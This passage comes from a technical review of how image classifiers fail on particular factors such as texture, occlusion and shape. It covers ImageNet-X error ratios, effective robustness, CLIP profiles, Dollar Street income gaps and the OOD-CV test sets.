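|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 55.0% | 15.0 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 67.1% | 12.9 | 1.64 |
| 90% | 81.1% | 8.9 | 1.89 |
| 95% | 89.4% | 5.6 | 2.13 |

Nothing about the factor has changed, but the weakness appears to grow when measured by the error ratio and to shrink when measured by the difference in points. The error ratio for easy factors falls instead, for example from 0.80 at 70% accuracy to 0.72 at 90%, so the error profile spreads out as the model improves.

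Idrissi and colleagues observed that error ratios grew with model size across six EfficientNets, a series of convolutional networks. Larger versions are usually more accurate, so the drift that comes with higher accuracy would produce some of this growth, though perhaps not all. The expected drift depends on the scale on which the gap is held fixed. With log odds, the ratio rises from 1.5 at 70% accuracy to 1.75 at 90%, rather than to 1.89.

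On either scale, a fixed gap keeps the ratio above 1 at every accuracy short of 100%. We should therefore expect a factor to be persistent, meaning that its ratio stays above 1 as models improve, unless something closes the gap. If the ratio stayed at exactly 1.5 as accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, that would be a sign of relative progress, because the error rate on the factor would have fallen to 15% instead of the expected 18.9%.

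### Ceilings on the ratio

No model can get more than 100% of a group wrong, so the highest possible error ratio is 1 / (1 − overall accuracy). This limit matters when comparing models with very different accuracies. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, calculated error ratios for a CLIP transformer with 67.0% zero-shot accuracy and a supervised one with 85.5%. The CLIP model's overall error rate is 33%, so its ratios can't exceed about 3.0. The supervised model's error rate is 14.5%, so its ratios could reach 6.9.

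Few real ratios come near these ceilings, but the difference in denominators also affects lower ratios. If both models got 40% of the texture images wrong, the CLIP model's ratio would be 1.2 and the supervised model's 2.8. If both had the same probit gap instead, a ratio of 2.0 for the supervised model would correspond to 1.6 for the CLIP model. Vishniakov and colleagues found lower ratios for CLIP, but they note that the ratio is relative to overall accuracy, which differs by about 18 points between the two kinds of model, so a lower ratio doesn't mean fewer mistakes on the factor.

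Groups with only a few images can reach the highest possible error ratio by chance. Idrissi and colleagues list error ratios for the self-supervised model DINO for each broad kind of object. For birds, object blocking and shape both have a ratio of 12.9, and four other factors have a ratio of 0. The identical high values suggest that DINO got every image in both groups wrong, which would put its error rate on all birds at about 7.8%. Each of these groups probably contains at most a few images.

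### Factor-level effective robustness

Another way to allow for a model's overall accuracy is to use it to predict the model's accuracy on a factor, then check whether the model does better or worse than predicted. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced this idea, called effective robustness, for comparing two test sets. In its example, one model falls from 80% on the standard set to 75% on a harder set, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the harder set only because it is more accurate in general.

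Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, extended the measure to single factors:

factor-level effective robustness = factor accuracy − β(overall accuracy)

Here β is the factor accuracy expected at a given overall accuracy. It comes from a straight line through many models on the probit scale:

probit(β(x)) = a × probit(x) + b

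The slope a and the intercept b vary by factor. In the drift table, a is 1 and b is −0.40, so a model with 90% overall accuracy should get 81.1% on the factor. If it gets 84%, its effective robustness is +2.9 points. Its error ratio is still 1.6, so the factor remains a weakness, but a smaller one than usual for models this accurate.

This measure can't reveal a weakness that all models share equally, because the fitted line already includes it. If every model did equally badly on a factor, given its overall accuracy, they would all score zero. The shared weakness would appear only as the line's distance below the diagonal where factor accuracy equals overall accuracy.

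The result also depends on which models define the line. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs only to models trained on standard ImageNet without any special method for robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines for models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, a large collection of Flickr images. A CLIP model could look more or less robust depending on which line it is compared with.

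A positive score can also come with lower accuracy. Taori and colleagues used sets of nearly identical video frames to test models trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to pixels. On one such test, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 without this training.

### Which measure to use, and how many images it needs

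Factor accuracy is the most useful measure for choosing a model for a camera that often sees partly hidden objects, because it estimates how often the model will be right on such pictures. The error ratio is better for finding which kinds of image a particular model handles unusually badly. It also works for comparing models of similar overall accuracy, but the probit gap is a fairer comparison when accuracies differ a lot. Factor-level effective robustness is suited to testing whether a training method helps with a factor beyond its general effect on accuracy.

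None of these measures accounts for how common a factor is, which mattered a lot for the heavily hidden objects that Hoiem and colleagues studied. In the worked example, correcting all 27 of the model's object-blocking errors would raise its overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. Pose has a ratio of only 0.80 but accounts for 24% of the model's errors.

To estimate a ratio R to within plus or minus h at 95% confidence, when the overall error rate is e, a factor needs roughly

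n = 3.84 × R × (1 − R × e) / (e × h²)

images. For a true ratio of 2, this gives:

| Overall accuracy | Images needed for ±0.5 | Images needed for ±0.25 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 84% | 130 | 520 |
| 90% | 250 | 980 |
| 95% | 550 | 2,200 |

A precision of ±0.5 is enough to tell a ratio of 2 from that of an average factor, but ±0.25 is a more useful target for ranking factors. At 84% accuracy, eight of the sixteen factors have enough top-factor images to meet that target. The ratio for texture, which has 283 images, would be uncertain by about ±0.34, and the ratio for object blocking by about ±0.64. Tu and colleagues kept only ten factors because the other six, which have the smallest top-factor groups, had too few test images.

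More accurate models need larger groups of images because they make fewer errors. At 90% accuracy, only five factors have enough images for ±0.25, and at 95%, only pose, background, colour and pattern do.

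## Surveys of many models on the same labelled images

Researchers have used ImageNet-X mostly to compare many models and see whether they fail on the same kinds of picture. Idrissi and colleagues published the largest comparison alongside the labels, and concluded that vision models have the same weaknesses whatever their architecture, training data or training method. In two later studies that added CLIP models, the hardest factors stayed much the same, but how much harder they were than average varied a good deal.

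### Similar profiles in 2,200 classifiers

Idrissi and colleagues tested about 2,200 trained models on the labelled validation images. Many came from a public collection of classifiers that Taori and colleagues assembled to study effective robustness. The rest included self-supervised models such as DINO and SimCLR, which learns to match differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same picture. The main plots show 209 models. Most of these are convolutional networks and few are vision transformers, so the results describe convolutional networks better than transformers.

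The plots divide the models into four groups: supervised on ImageNet-1k alone, supervised on more data, self-supervised, and trained with a "robustness intervention". A robustness intervention is a training method meant to make models more robust, such as CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another.

For each factor, Idrissi and colleagues plotted accuracy on the images where it was the top factor against overall accuracy. Models with similar overall accuracy had very similar factor accuracies, whichever group they belonged to. Some of this agreement is automatic. The pose images make up 30% of the validation set, so accuracy on them has to follow overall accuracy closely. The models also range from around 40% to over 80% accuracy, which is wide enough to make even a loose relationship look close.

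Most models did poorly on images labelled subcategory, texture, object blocking, multiple objects or shape. They did well on images labelled pose, pattern, brighter, partial view, background, colour, larger or darker. For images labelled person blocking or style, the best models seemed to have closed the gap between their accuracy on these images and their overall accuracy.

Two of the five hard factors, object blocking and multiple objects, have very few images when each image is grouped by its top factor. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the analysis with every factor the annotators had ticked, which makes the groups much larger, and report that their main conclusions still hold. Only 2% of the images ticked for multiple objects have it as their top factor, so the second result for that factor comes almost entirely from different photographs. The table ranks the factors from hardest (1)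 to easiest (16) by the order of the bars in their two charts of error ratios.

| Factor | Rank by top factor | Images | Rank by all ticks | Images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Texture | 1 | 283 | 2 | 878 |
| Subcategory | 2 | 586 | 1 | 3,606 |
| Object blocking | 3 | 80 | 6 | 219 |
| Person blocking | 4 | 60 | 4 | 105 |
| Multiple objects | 5 | 41 | 3 | 1,837 |
| Shape | 6 | 675 | 5 | 1,889 |
| Style | 7 | 44 | 13 | 574 |
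| Smaller | 8 | 1,449 | 9 | 2,866 |
| Darker | 9 | 123 | 8 | 515 |
| Larger | 10 | 151 | 11 | 390 |
| Colour | 11 | 6,138 | 10 | 12,995 |
| Background | 12 | 14,743 | 14 | 35,467 |
| Partial view | 13 | 640 | 12 | 1,504 |
| Brighter | 14 | 45 | 7 | 95 |
| Pattern | 15 | 5,938 | 15 | 15,401 |
| Pose | 16 | 15,031 | 16 | 39,862 |

The same six factors are hardest in both versions, and the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.84. Only style and brighter change rank by more than three places, and they have two of the three smallest top-factor groups. Style is among the easiest factors when measured on 574 images instead of 44, so the best models may never have had much of a gap to close on it. The two versions still share annotators and some photographs, and wrong class labels affect both.

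Models trained on larger datasets had higher accuracy across the factors, but their weaknesses may have been just as pronounced, since any rise in overall accuracy tends to raise accuracy on every factor. It is more surprising that the robustness interventions did not significantly improve factor accuracy, because they are meant to help with unusual images.

Idrissi and colleagues also compared the four groups' error ratios with the Alexander-Govern test, which checks whether several groups have the same mean without assuming that they are equally spread out. Self-supervised models had slightly lower ratios than the others on colour, larger, darker, style, object blocking, subcategory and texture. Models supervised on more data had lower ratios on person blocking. Idrissi and colleagues call these differences minor. Part of the self-supervised advantage may come from lower accuracy, which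 by itself pulls the ratios of hard factors towards 1, since the self-supervised models of that time were usually less accurate than supervised ones. The test can also miss real differences, because each group mixes models of very different accuracy and the resulting spread makes the groups harder to tell apart.

The same drift makes another result harder to interpret. Across models, the error ratio for texture had a correlation of 0.98 with the error ratio on ObjectNet, the test set with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The correlations for subcategory and shape were 0.97 and 0.96. But the ratios share a denominator, the model's overall error rate, and tend to rise together as accuracy rises, so they could correlate strongly even if texture had nothing to do with failures on ObjectNet. The correlations therefore don't show that a model which handled unusual textures better would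 also do better on ObjectNet.

### Models that depart from the pattern

Texture is the clearest exception in Idrissi and colleagues' results. Their ResNet-50 has an error ratio of 2.48 on texture images, and their vision transformer has a ratio of about 2.1. A ResNet-50 gets 20% to 24% of the validation images wrong, depending on how it was trained, so it fails on roughly 50% to 60% of the texture images. The transformer fails on about 34%. Drift can't explain the ResNet-50's higher ratio, because drift would make the ratio higher for the more accurate model, the transformer.

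The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, though. The transformer had trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The prototypes were also the images that were easiest for ResNet-50, so images that differ from them may be especially hard for that model.

In a second comparison, between three ResNets and three vision transformers, the transformers had the advantage on three factors: partial view, darker and multiple objects. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that transformers handle multiple objects better because, unlike ResNets, they don't average their features over the whole image in the last step. This is plausible, but of the three factors, only partial view has more than 123 top-factor images.

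SimCLR has a ratio of 1.22 for multiple objects and an ordinary ResNet-50 has 2.03, although both use the same kind of network. Most of this gap comes from SimCLR's higher overall error rate, and the difference in the number of failures is small. The ResNet-50 must have failed on 17 to 20 of the 41 pictures. SimCLR's ratio corresponds to 15 failures if it gets about 30% of all images wrong, which is typical for a network of that size. DINO and the supervised vision transformer, which also share an architecture but differ in training, have almost the same ratios on every factor.

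Increasing network size had opposite effects in two convolutional series. The ratios rose across the EfficientNets, most of all in the largest one, but fell for most factors across ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. The ResNet result is more informative because the ratios for hard factors should rise as accuracy improves.

Object blocking was the exception, with a ratio that grew considerably worse in deeper ResNets. The ratio can rise even when a network makes no more mistakes on blocked objects. For example, if a network fails on 40 of the 80 blocked objects at every depth while its overall error falls from 24% to 22%, its ratio rises from 2.08 to 2.27.

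Profiles also differ between kinds of object. The transformer's accuracy is lowest on vessels (67.2%), snakes (72.4%) and commodities such as clothing (73.0%). Object blocking is among its worst factors for vessels and snakes, but for commodities the worst are style, darkness, larger objects and texture. People blocking the view hardly matter for commodities, with a ratio of 0.9, while the ratio for equipment is 4.1. This may be because pictures of clothes usually include a person wearing them.

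Most of these finer profiles rest on very few photographs. For dogs, the transformer has a ratio of 3.9 on both multiple objects and person blocking. Its accuracy on dogs is 75.7%, which makes 4.1 the highest possible ratio, so it probably failed on nearly every image in both groups. For snakes, each of the four models that Idrissi and colleagues list has the same ratio on object blocking as on person blocking, probably because all four failed on every picture in both groups. For wheeled vehicles, the person-blocking ratio is 0 for DINO and 5.2 for the transformer, and a single photograph could produce that difference. Comparisons by kind of object are more trustworthy for common factors. For example, the ratio for pose is between 0.4 and 0.6 for food in all four models, and about 0.8 for dogs.

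### CLIP models have flatter profiles

Tu and colleagues compared 83 CLIP models with 127 other classifiers. Of the CLIP models, 51 classified images zero-shot and 32 had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled ImageNet images. The other classifiers were supervised on ImageNet-1k, pretrained on larger datasets, or (in eight cases) self-supervised. An extended version of the study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), covers 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned CLIP models, including 25 trained on collections of 14 million to 1 billion images. These additions extend the comparison to less accurate CLIP models, and the main findings stay the same.

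Both versions use factor-level effective robustness, which compares each model's accuracy on a factor with the accuracy expected from its overall accuracy. CLIP models did better than the others on the factors subcategory, smaller, colour, shape, texture and larger. They did worse on pose and partial view, and about the same on background.

Of the ten factors in the study, the six on which CLIP does better are the six that were hardest for Idrissi and colleagues' models by top factor, and the two on which it does worse are among the four easiest. CLIP models have the same strengths and weaknesses as other models, but in a milder form. Their poor result on pose also results partly from their good results elsewhere. If two models have the same overall accuracy and one makes fewer mistakes on texture, shape and small objects, it must make more mistakes on other images, and pose is the largest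 group.

CLIP's training data could explain the flatter profile, since captioned pictures from the web probably include more unusual textures and shapes than ImageNet does. But zero-shot classification could also flatten a profile by adding mistakes unrelated to how the object looks. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "notebook computer" and "laptop", which *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats as equivalent because they are two names for the same thing. A zero-shot model has to guess between them and will often be wrong, whatever the pose, lighting or texture. Such mistakes raise the error rate on both easy and hard images, which pulls all the ratios towards 1.

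Relative to their overall accuracy, CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet labels did better than zero-shot ones on pattern and partial view, and worse on texture and larger. As both explanations predict, this moved them back towards the steeper profile of ordinary classifiers. Tu and colleagues suspect that the models learn misleading associations during fine-tuning. The models also learn which name ImageNet uses for which object, and the results can't separate these effects.

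Changing the prompts could have helped settle the question, since a better prompt reduces naming mistakes without changing how the model represents the image. Tu and colleagues tried five other sets of prompts, most of them written by language models, on five CLIP models. The models stayed on the same trend between overall accuracy and factor accuracy. But for the two models with published scores, average accuracy varied by at most three points between prompts, which is probably too little to reveal a change in the profile.

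The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the method. CoOp, which leaves the CLIP network unchanged and learns only the wording of the prompt, kept the zero-shot profile, as did the related method PromptSRC. Contrastive fine-tuning, in which the model continues to match images with text, improved results on images labelled "pattern" but worsened them on images labelled "larger".

Tu and colleagues also measured shape bias with pictures that combine the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of correct answers that follow the shape. It was 0.575 for one zero-shot CLIP transformer, 0.401 after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and 0.561 after contrastive fine-tuning. The drop after ordinary fine-tuning fits the loss of accuracy on texture images. Both methods used the ImageNet pictures, so the pictures are not the only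 cause of the drop.

CLIP's profile depended more on the source of its training data than on the amount. Models trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, did better on shape but worse on background and pose than models trained on WIT, the collection behind OpenAI's original CLIP. LAION models followed the same trend whether they trained on 80 million image-caption pairs or 2 billion. The additional data made them more accurate but didn't change which images were relatively hard for them.

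Cleaner data seems to have the same effect. A medium-sized CLIP transformer trained on LAION's 2 billion pairs got 60% of the shape images and 67% of the colour images right. When trained on DFN, a filtered collection of similar size, it got 66% and 73% right. Both factors gained six points, so the gap between them stayed at seven. Shape accuracy was 3 to 12 points lower than colour accuracy in all fourteen models in this comparison.

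In the extended study by Tu and colleagues, every model's factor accuracy for smaller, shape and texture was below its overall accuracy. They think training sets contain too few examples of such variation, so models learn to rely on typical sizes, shapes and textures, whereas background and cropped objects vary so much in ordinary photographs that models learn to cope with them. The explanation is reasonable, but they didn't count how often each factor occurs in the training data. The results also don't cover blocking or multiple objects, which are not among the study's ten factors.

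### Four matched models

A collection of hundreds of public models mixes differences in architecture, size, data and accuracy. Vishniakov and colleagues instead chose four models, two vision transformers and two ConvNeXts (a modern type of convolutional network), each with 87 to 89 million parameters. One model of each type was trained with supervision, first on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, and both reach 85.5% accuracy. The other two are CLIP models trained on 400 million LAION image-text pairs, with zero-shot accuracies of 67.0% for the transformer and 66.3% for the ConvNeXt.

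This design compares architectures fairly, and they turned out to be very similar. The supervised transformer and ConvNeXt had clearly different error ratios only on style and person blocking. The CLIP versions differed on multiple objects, style and darker. None of these factors has more than 123 top-factor images, and three have 60 or fewer, so chance could explain most or all of the differences.

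All four models had their highest ratio on texture. They also all had high ratios on smaller, object blocking, person blocking, shape and subcategory. The high ratios on person blocking partly conflict with Idrissi and colleagues' view that the best models had nearly closed that gap, since the supervised models here were as accurate as almost any in the earlier survey. With 60 photographs, neither result is secure.

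The CLIP models had lower ratios than the supervised ones, especially on shape, subcategory, texture, object blocking and darker. Averaged over the factors, the ratio was 1.19 for the CLIP transformer and 1.45 for the supervised one. The CLIP models still made more mistakes. The CLIP transformer's overall error was 33%, so it got about 39% wrong on an average factor, compared with about 21% for the supervised transformer.

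Drift accounts for some of the difference in the ratios. If a CLIP transformer with a ratio of 1.19 at 67.0% accuracy kept the same probit gap and improved to 85.5%, its ratio would rise to about 1.29, over a third of the way to the supervised model's 1.45. For the ConvNeXts, the same calculation raises CLIP's average from 1.23 to 1.36, well over half of the way to the supervised model's 1.43. The calculation is rough because it treats the average of many factors as a single factor. A real difference probably remains, as one would expect from the results of Tu and colleagues.

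Larger models show the same pattern. Vishniakov and colleagues tested bigger CLIP models with accuracies between 74.8% and 78.6%, and the models' average ratios rose to between 1.26 and 1.33. These models were also trained on five times as many image–caption pairs, so network size wasn't the only difference. Among supervised models, the average ratio stayed between 1.43 and 1.50 at every size, from 22 million to 632 million parameters.

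Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that texture bias, the tendency to classify an object by its surface more than its outline, explains the high ratios on texture. Their figures on shape bias give this only limited support. From the smallest supervised transformer to the largest, the share of decisions that followed the shape rose from 35.0% to 57.1%, but the average error ratio went from 1.46 to 1.50. If relying on texture caused much of these models' trouble with unusual pictures, a change that large should have lowered the average. It may still have lowered the ratio for texture alone. Shape bias is also measured on mixed pictures in which the surface suggests a different class from the shape, while the texture label includes cases like a shorn sheep, whose changed surface doesn't suggest another class.

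### How similar the profiles are

All three studies describe their models as consistent. The best-supported version of that claim is that the same factors are hardest for different models. Texture and shape are hard in every study, and small objects are hard in the two that included CLIP. Subcategory is at or near the top in Idrissi and colleagues' study and has a high ratio in all four of Vishniakov and colleagues' models. The evidence for object blocking is weaker because only two studies tested it, both on the same small set of photographs.

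The size of the weakness is much less consistent across models. On texture images, ResNet-50 failed on at least half and the vision transformer on about a third. CLIP models have smaller gaps than other models at the same accuracy on six factors. For somebody choosing a model to sort second-hand clothes or identify old furniture, these differences matter more than texture's place near the top of every list.

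Models may also differ on a factor even when no difference was found. The interval for a single model's error ratio on object blocking is more than one unit wide, so two models could have quite different weaknesses that the labels would not reveal. The evidence for similarity is stronger on the larger groups. With 675 shape images and an error rate of 30%, the 95% interval is about 3.5 points either way. The matched transformer and ConvNeXt showed no clear difference on shape, so their error rates could differ by a few points but not by fifteen.

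Models with similar ratios can still fail on different photographs. Two models can each get a third of the texture images wrong but share few of those mistakes. Mania and Sra's work on agreement between ImageNet classifiers suggests that the mistakes would normally overlap a lot, but the factor surveys report only totals for each group, which don't show the overlap.

### Encoders from 2025 and 2026

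As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published ImageNet-X factor results for DINOv3, SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder, which had the highest validation score of the CLIP-type models in DINOv3's own comparison. The same appears true of multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input. The newest models with factor results are those in the extended study by Tu and colleagues, such as ViTamin and the first SigLIP, and later models have only overall scores.

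| Model | Type | ImageNet validation, linear probe | ObjectNet | 625 ImageNet classes, official labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perception Encoder | CLIP-type | 89.3% | 80.2% | – |
| SigLIP 2 | CLIP-type | 89.1% | 78.6% | 84.1% |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 88.4% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model | – | – | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | – | – | 68.7% |

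The first two columns of scores, which come from Siméoni and colleagues, suggest that newer profiles may differ from older ones. DINOv3 is 1.1 points more accurate than DINOv2 on the validation set, but 12.6 points more accurate on ObjectNet, where it scores 79.0% and DINOv2 scores 66.4%. If DINOv3 had the same probit gap between the two test sets as DINOv2, it would score about 68% on ObjectNet. ObjectNet changes several factors at once, so the improvement could have come from any of them. But because it was much larger than overall accuracy would predict, the ImageNet-X results for older self-supervised models may not apply to newer ones.

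Results on a different task also suggest that model families differ in how they handle pose and occlusion. *PoseBench* (2026) tests whether an encoder can retrieve images by an object's pose and scores the results from 0 to 1. Between template images and real photographs, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.69 for DINOv3, from 0.90 to 0.63 for the CLIP models, and from 0.88 to 0.52 for DeiT III, the series that includes the supervised transformer in Vishniakov and colleagues' study. When most of the object was hidden, DINOv2 lost the least and the ordinary supervised transformers were among those that lost the most. An encoder can lose information about pose and still recognise the object, so these results don't contradict the low pose ratios on ImageNet-X, but they do show differences that a classification test could miss.

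The last column comes from Kisel and colleagues, who left out most wild animals because the species are hard to label. Its scores therefore can't be compared with those for all 1,000 classes. The models also answered in different ways. DINOv3 compared each picture with the training images, SigLIP 2 worked zero-shot, and the language models wrote an answer, which the researchers matched to the closest class name. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several generations of more capable models have followed it.

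Language models' scores depend heavily on how the question is asked. Qwen3-VL scored 68.7% when it could name the object freely, but 63.9% when it had to pick from a list of all 1,000 classes and any answer outside the list counted as wrong. GPT-4o did better with the list, scoring 75.4% against 70.9%. A factor profile for such a model would include failures to follow the answer format as well as failures to recognise the object. Like naming mistakes in CLIP, the format failures could make the profile flatter than one based on recognition failures alone.

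The closest thing to factor results for multimodal models is Tu and colleagues' test of LLaVA, which connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model. They showed the model computer-generated pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, materials or textures, and gave it four class names to choose from. When the three wrong names were the ones that confused CLIP most, the best version of LLaVA got 57% right on backgrounds, 45% on materials and 42% on textures. Two versions with other language models also did worst on texture. When the wrong names came from ResNet-50's mistakes instead, the best version scored between 89% and 92% on all three, and texture was no longer its lowest score. Texture still seems difficult for a multimodal model built on CLIP, at least when the alternatives are confusing. These results don't measure how often the model fails on ordinary photographs, because the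 pictures and answer choices were selected to cause mistakes.

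## Factor labels on photographs from outside ImageNet

The ImageNet-X surveys all used the same photographs. Photographs from other sources can show whether texture, occlusion and the other hard factors also cause errors outside that set.

### Household photographs from 54 countries

Dollar Street contains about 38,000 photographs of household objects, such as sofas, toothbrushes and stoves, from homes in 54 countries. Each picture comes with the household's location and income. Earlier studies had found that classifiers do worse on pictures from poorer homes. To find out why, Gustafson and colleagues had ten annotators label about 14,000 of the images with the sixteen ImageNet-X factors, following the same procedure as ImageNet-X.

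Annotators ticked 3.2 factors per image on average, compared with about 2.4 on ImageNet. Most factors were roughly as common in poor homes as in rich ones, but annotators ticked texture on 10.2% of low-income images, 4.2% of middle-income images and 2.0% of high-income images. Roofs, ceilings and floors varied most with income, while phones and pens hardly varied.

The prototypes probably contributed to the difference in texture. The researchers again used a ResNet-50 to select them and picked them by hand only where the network got no image right. Classifiers do better on pictures from richer homes, so most prototypes probably show such homes. A texture tick on a picture of a floor may mean that the floor doesn't look like one in a wealthy household.

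The researchers first tested a CLIP model, whose top-5 accuracy was 25.7% lower on low-income images than on high-income ones (apparently in percentage points). The gap was similar for a ResNet-50, a vision transformer, an MLP-Mixer (a network of simple feed-forward layers) and SEER, a self-supervised model trained on up to a billion images. BEiT, a self-supervised transformer, was less accurate overall but had a similar gap.

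Gustafson and colleagues looked for simpler explanations. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with the number of ImageNet-21k training images per class (0.10 to 0.22) and had almost no relation to image resolution, measured in dots per inch. But dots per inch is a poor measure of image quality, because a blurred photograph can have the same value as a sharp one. Region is also hard to separate from income, since more than half of the low-income images come from Africa and none come from Europe.

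The factor labels were more closely related to accuracy. In the quarter of classes whose mix of factors changed most between income groups, accuracy fell three times as much as in the quarter whose mix changed least.

### Texture and the income gap

Across all incomes, CLIP had error ratios of 1.88 on texture, 1.76 on occlusion and 1.73 on small objects. (The paper reports these ratios minus 1.) Texture, occlusion and shape were consistently among the worst factors for every model compared. This is good evidence that the ImageNet-X results for texture and shape don't depend on one set of photographs, although the two sets share a labelling method and a ResNet-50 chose the prototypes for both.

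In low-income homes, CLIP's ratio was 2.7 for texture, 2.2 for occlusion and 1.9 for darker lighting. In high-income homes, small objects had the highest ratio, 3.8, and texture was not among the five worst factors. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that texture, occlusion and darker lighting are the factors most associated with the income gap.

These group ratios probably exaggerate the weakness. The paper gives texture a ratio of 8.2 among African sofas. If this compared CLIP's mistakes on African sofas with all African sofas, CLIP would have to get at least 88% of them right, because the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the error rate. But the paper lists African sofas among the classes with the lowest accuracy in any region, so the researchers almost certainly compared the mistakes in one group with the factor's frequency in a wider set of images.

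If they did the same for income groups, the ratio of 2.7 mostly reflects how common unusual textures are in poor homes. The texture rate across all incomes, weighted by the paper's image counts, is about 4.8%. A ratio of 2.7 would mean that texture was marked on 13% of CLIP's low-income mistakes, compared with 10.2% of all low-income images. CLIP would then be only about 1.3 times as likely to misclassify a low-income image marked for texture as the average low-income image.

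Texture could explain at most 10.2 points of the 25.7-point accuracy gap, even if CLIP failed on every low-income image marked for texture, and only because of the texture. Occlusion and darker lighting differed little in frequency between income groups, so their frequency can't explain much of the rest. They could still lower accuracy more in poor homes, for example if the pictures there are much darker.

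The researchers also tested whether reducing a model's reliance on texture would help. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture, both trained on ImageNet-1k.

| Top-5 accuracy | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Texture-debiased ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All images | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Texture images, low income | 25.2% | 29.3% |
| Texture images, Africa | 18.6% | 21.6% |
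| Texture images, Asia | 24.4% | 25.0% |

The gain of 4.1 points on low-income texture images is much larger than the overall gain of 0.8 points, which suggests that the training helped with texture in particular. But the paper's counts imply at most about 390 low-income images with a texture tick, so the gain is at most about 16 more correct images. It is probably fewer, because only about half of the Dollar Street classes could be matched to ImageNet-1k classes. The paper doesn't report how many images only the ordinary network got right, so readers can't tell from it whether chance could explain the difference.

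There is even less evidence for a second suggested improvement. On images with the "larger" factor, CLIP scored 80.4% with a transformer encoder and 73.9% with a ResNet-101 encoder. Only about 50 images have this factor, so the difference is about three images.

### Disputed labels in Dollar Street

Annotators disagreed with the class label of 2,476 images, or 18.1% of those they labelled. If a class label is wrong, a model's correct answer counts as a mistake.

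Gustafson and colleagues suspected that people in different regions might use the same word for different things. They showed the disputed images to new annotators from several countries and collected 12,507 further judgements, about five per image. (The main text lists 79 annotators from six countries, but the appendix lists 44 from five.) Annotators from the region where the picture was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for annotators from elsewhere. The researchers concluded that regional differences in how people understand the labels were not a significant source of variation.

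The check answers that question, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. Even people from the same region rejected about half of the disputed labels. If half are wrong, about 9% of the labelled images have the wrong class.

The disputes are also concentrated in the classes with the widest income gap. The paper lists the factors behind CLIP's mistakes for five classes with very low accuracy in poor homes: sofas, toilet paper, living rooms, kitchen sinks and showers. All but living rooms are among the ten classes whose labels the second group of annotators rejected most often. They rejected the label "toilet paper" in 88.4% of their judgements on disputed images, and "refrigerators" in 83.5%.

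The likely reason is that Dollar Street asks households for photographs of particular items, and a household without toilet paper or a refrigerator may photograph whatever it uses instead. An annotator comparing a jug of water with three rolls of toilet paper could reasonably tick shape, colour and texture, the same three factors that the paper links to CLIP's mistakes on toilet paper in low-income homes. The paper does not report error ratios recalculated without the disputed images, which would show how much of the texture result depends on such cases.

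### OOD-CV: one unusual factor at a time

Several factors usually occur together in labelled photographs. For *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) instead looked for photographs with only one unusual property. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) They searched the web for ten classes of rigid objects, including aeroplanes, cars, chairs and sofas, using pairs of words such as "motorbike" and "batman". They discarded pictures with more than one unusual property.

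The remaining pictures formed separate test sets for shape, pose, texture, context and weather. For shape and pose, the researchers also split an existing dataset, PASCAL3D+, so that the shapes and poses in the test set didn't appear in the training set. Three annotators removed any training images that looked too much like the test images.

Failures on the texture set are harder to attribute to pose or background than failures on images labeled for texture in ImageNet-X. But the networks had already trained on ImageNet before the researchers trained them further on 8,532 PASCAL3D+ images, so their training data may already have included the unusual textures. Also, the texture, context and weather pictures all came from web searches, while the ordinary test images came from PASCAL3D+, so some of the loss of accuracy on these three factors may come from the change of source.

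*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) increased the number of newly collected pictures from 2,632 to 7,983, partly by adding Chinese searches on Baidu. It also added occlusion by pasting cut-out people, animals and plants over existing photographs. The cut-outs cover 40–60% of the object and 20–40% of the area around it. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on both versions.

| Test images | OOD-CV | OOD-CV-v2 | Images in v2 |
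|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 85.2% | 83.9% | 3,887 |
| Unusual pose | 73.8% | 76.1% | 1,426 |
| Unusual weather | 69.2% | 71.5% | 1,282 |
| Unusual shape | 73.2% | 68.7% | 2,250 |
| Unusual texture | 76.2% | 67.6% | 1,382 |
| Unusual context | 78.7% | 65.1% | 1,643 |
| Occlusion | – | 58.5% | 5,779 |

Every factor lowers accuracy in both versions, but their order of difficulty changes almost completely. Among the five original factors, context went from easiest in the first version to hardest in the second, while weather went from hardest to second easiest. The classes, the network and the selection method stayed the same, so the new pictures are the most likely cause.

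Accuracy on context fell by 13.6 points between the versions, which is too much to be explained by sampling error. With 1,643 images, the 95% interval is about 2.3 points either way. But sampling error makes the order of context, texture and shape in the second version uncertain, because their scores are within four points of each other.

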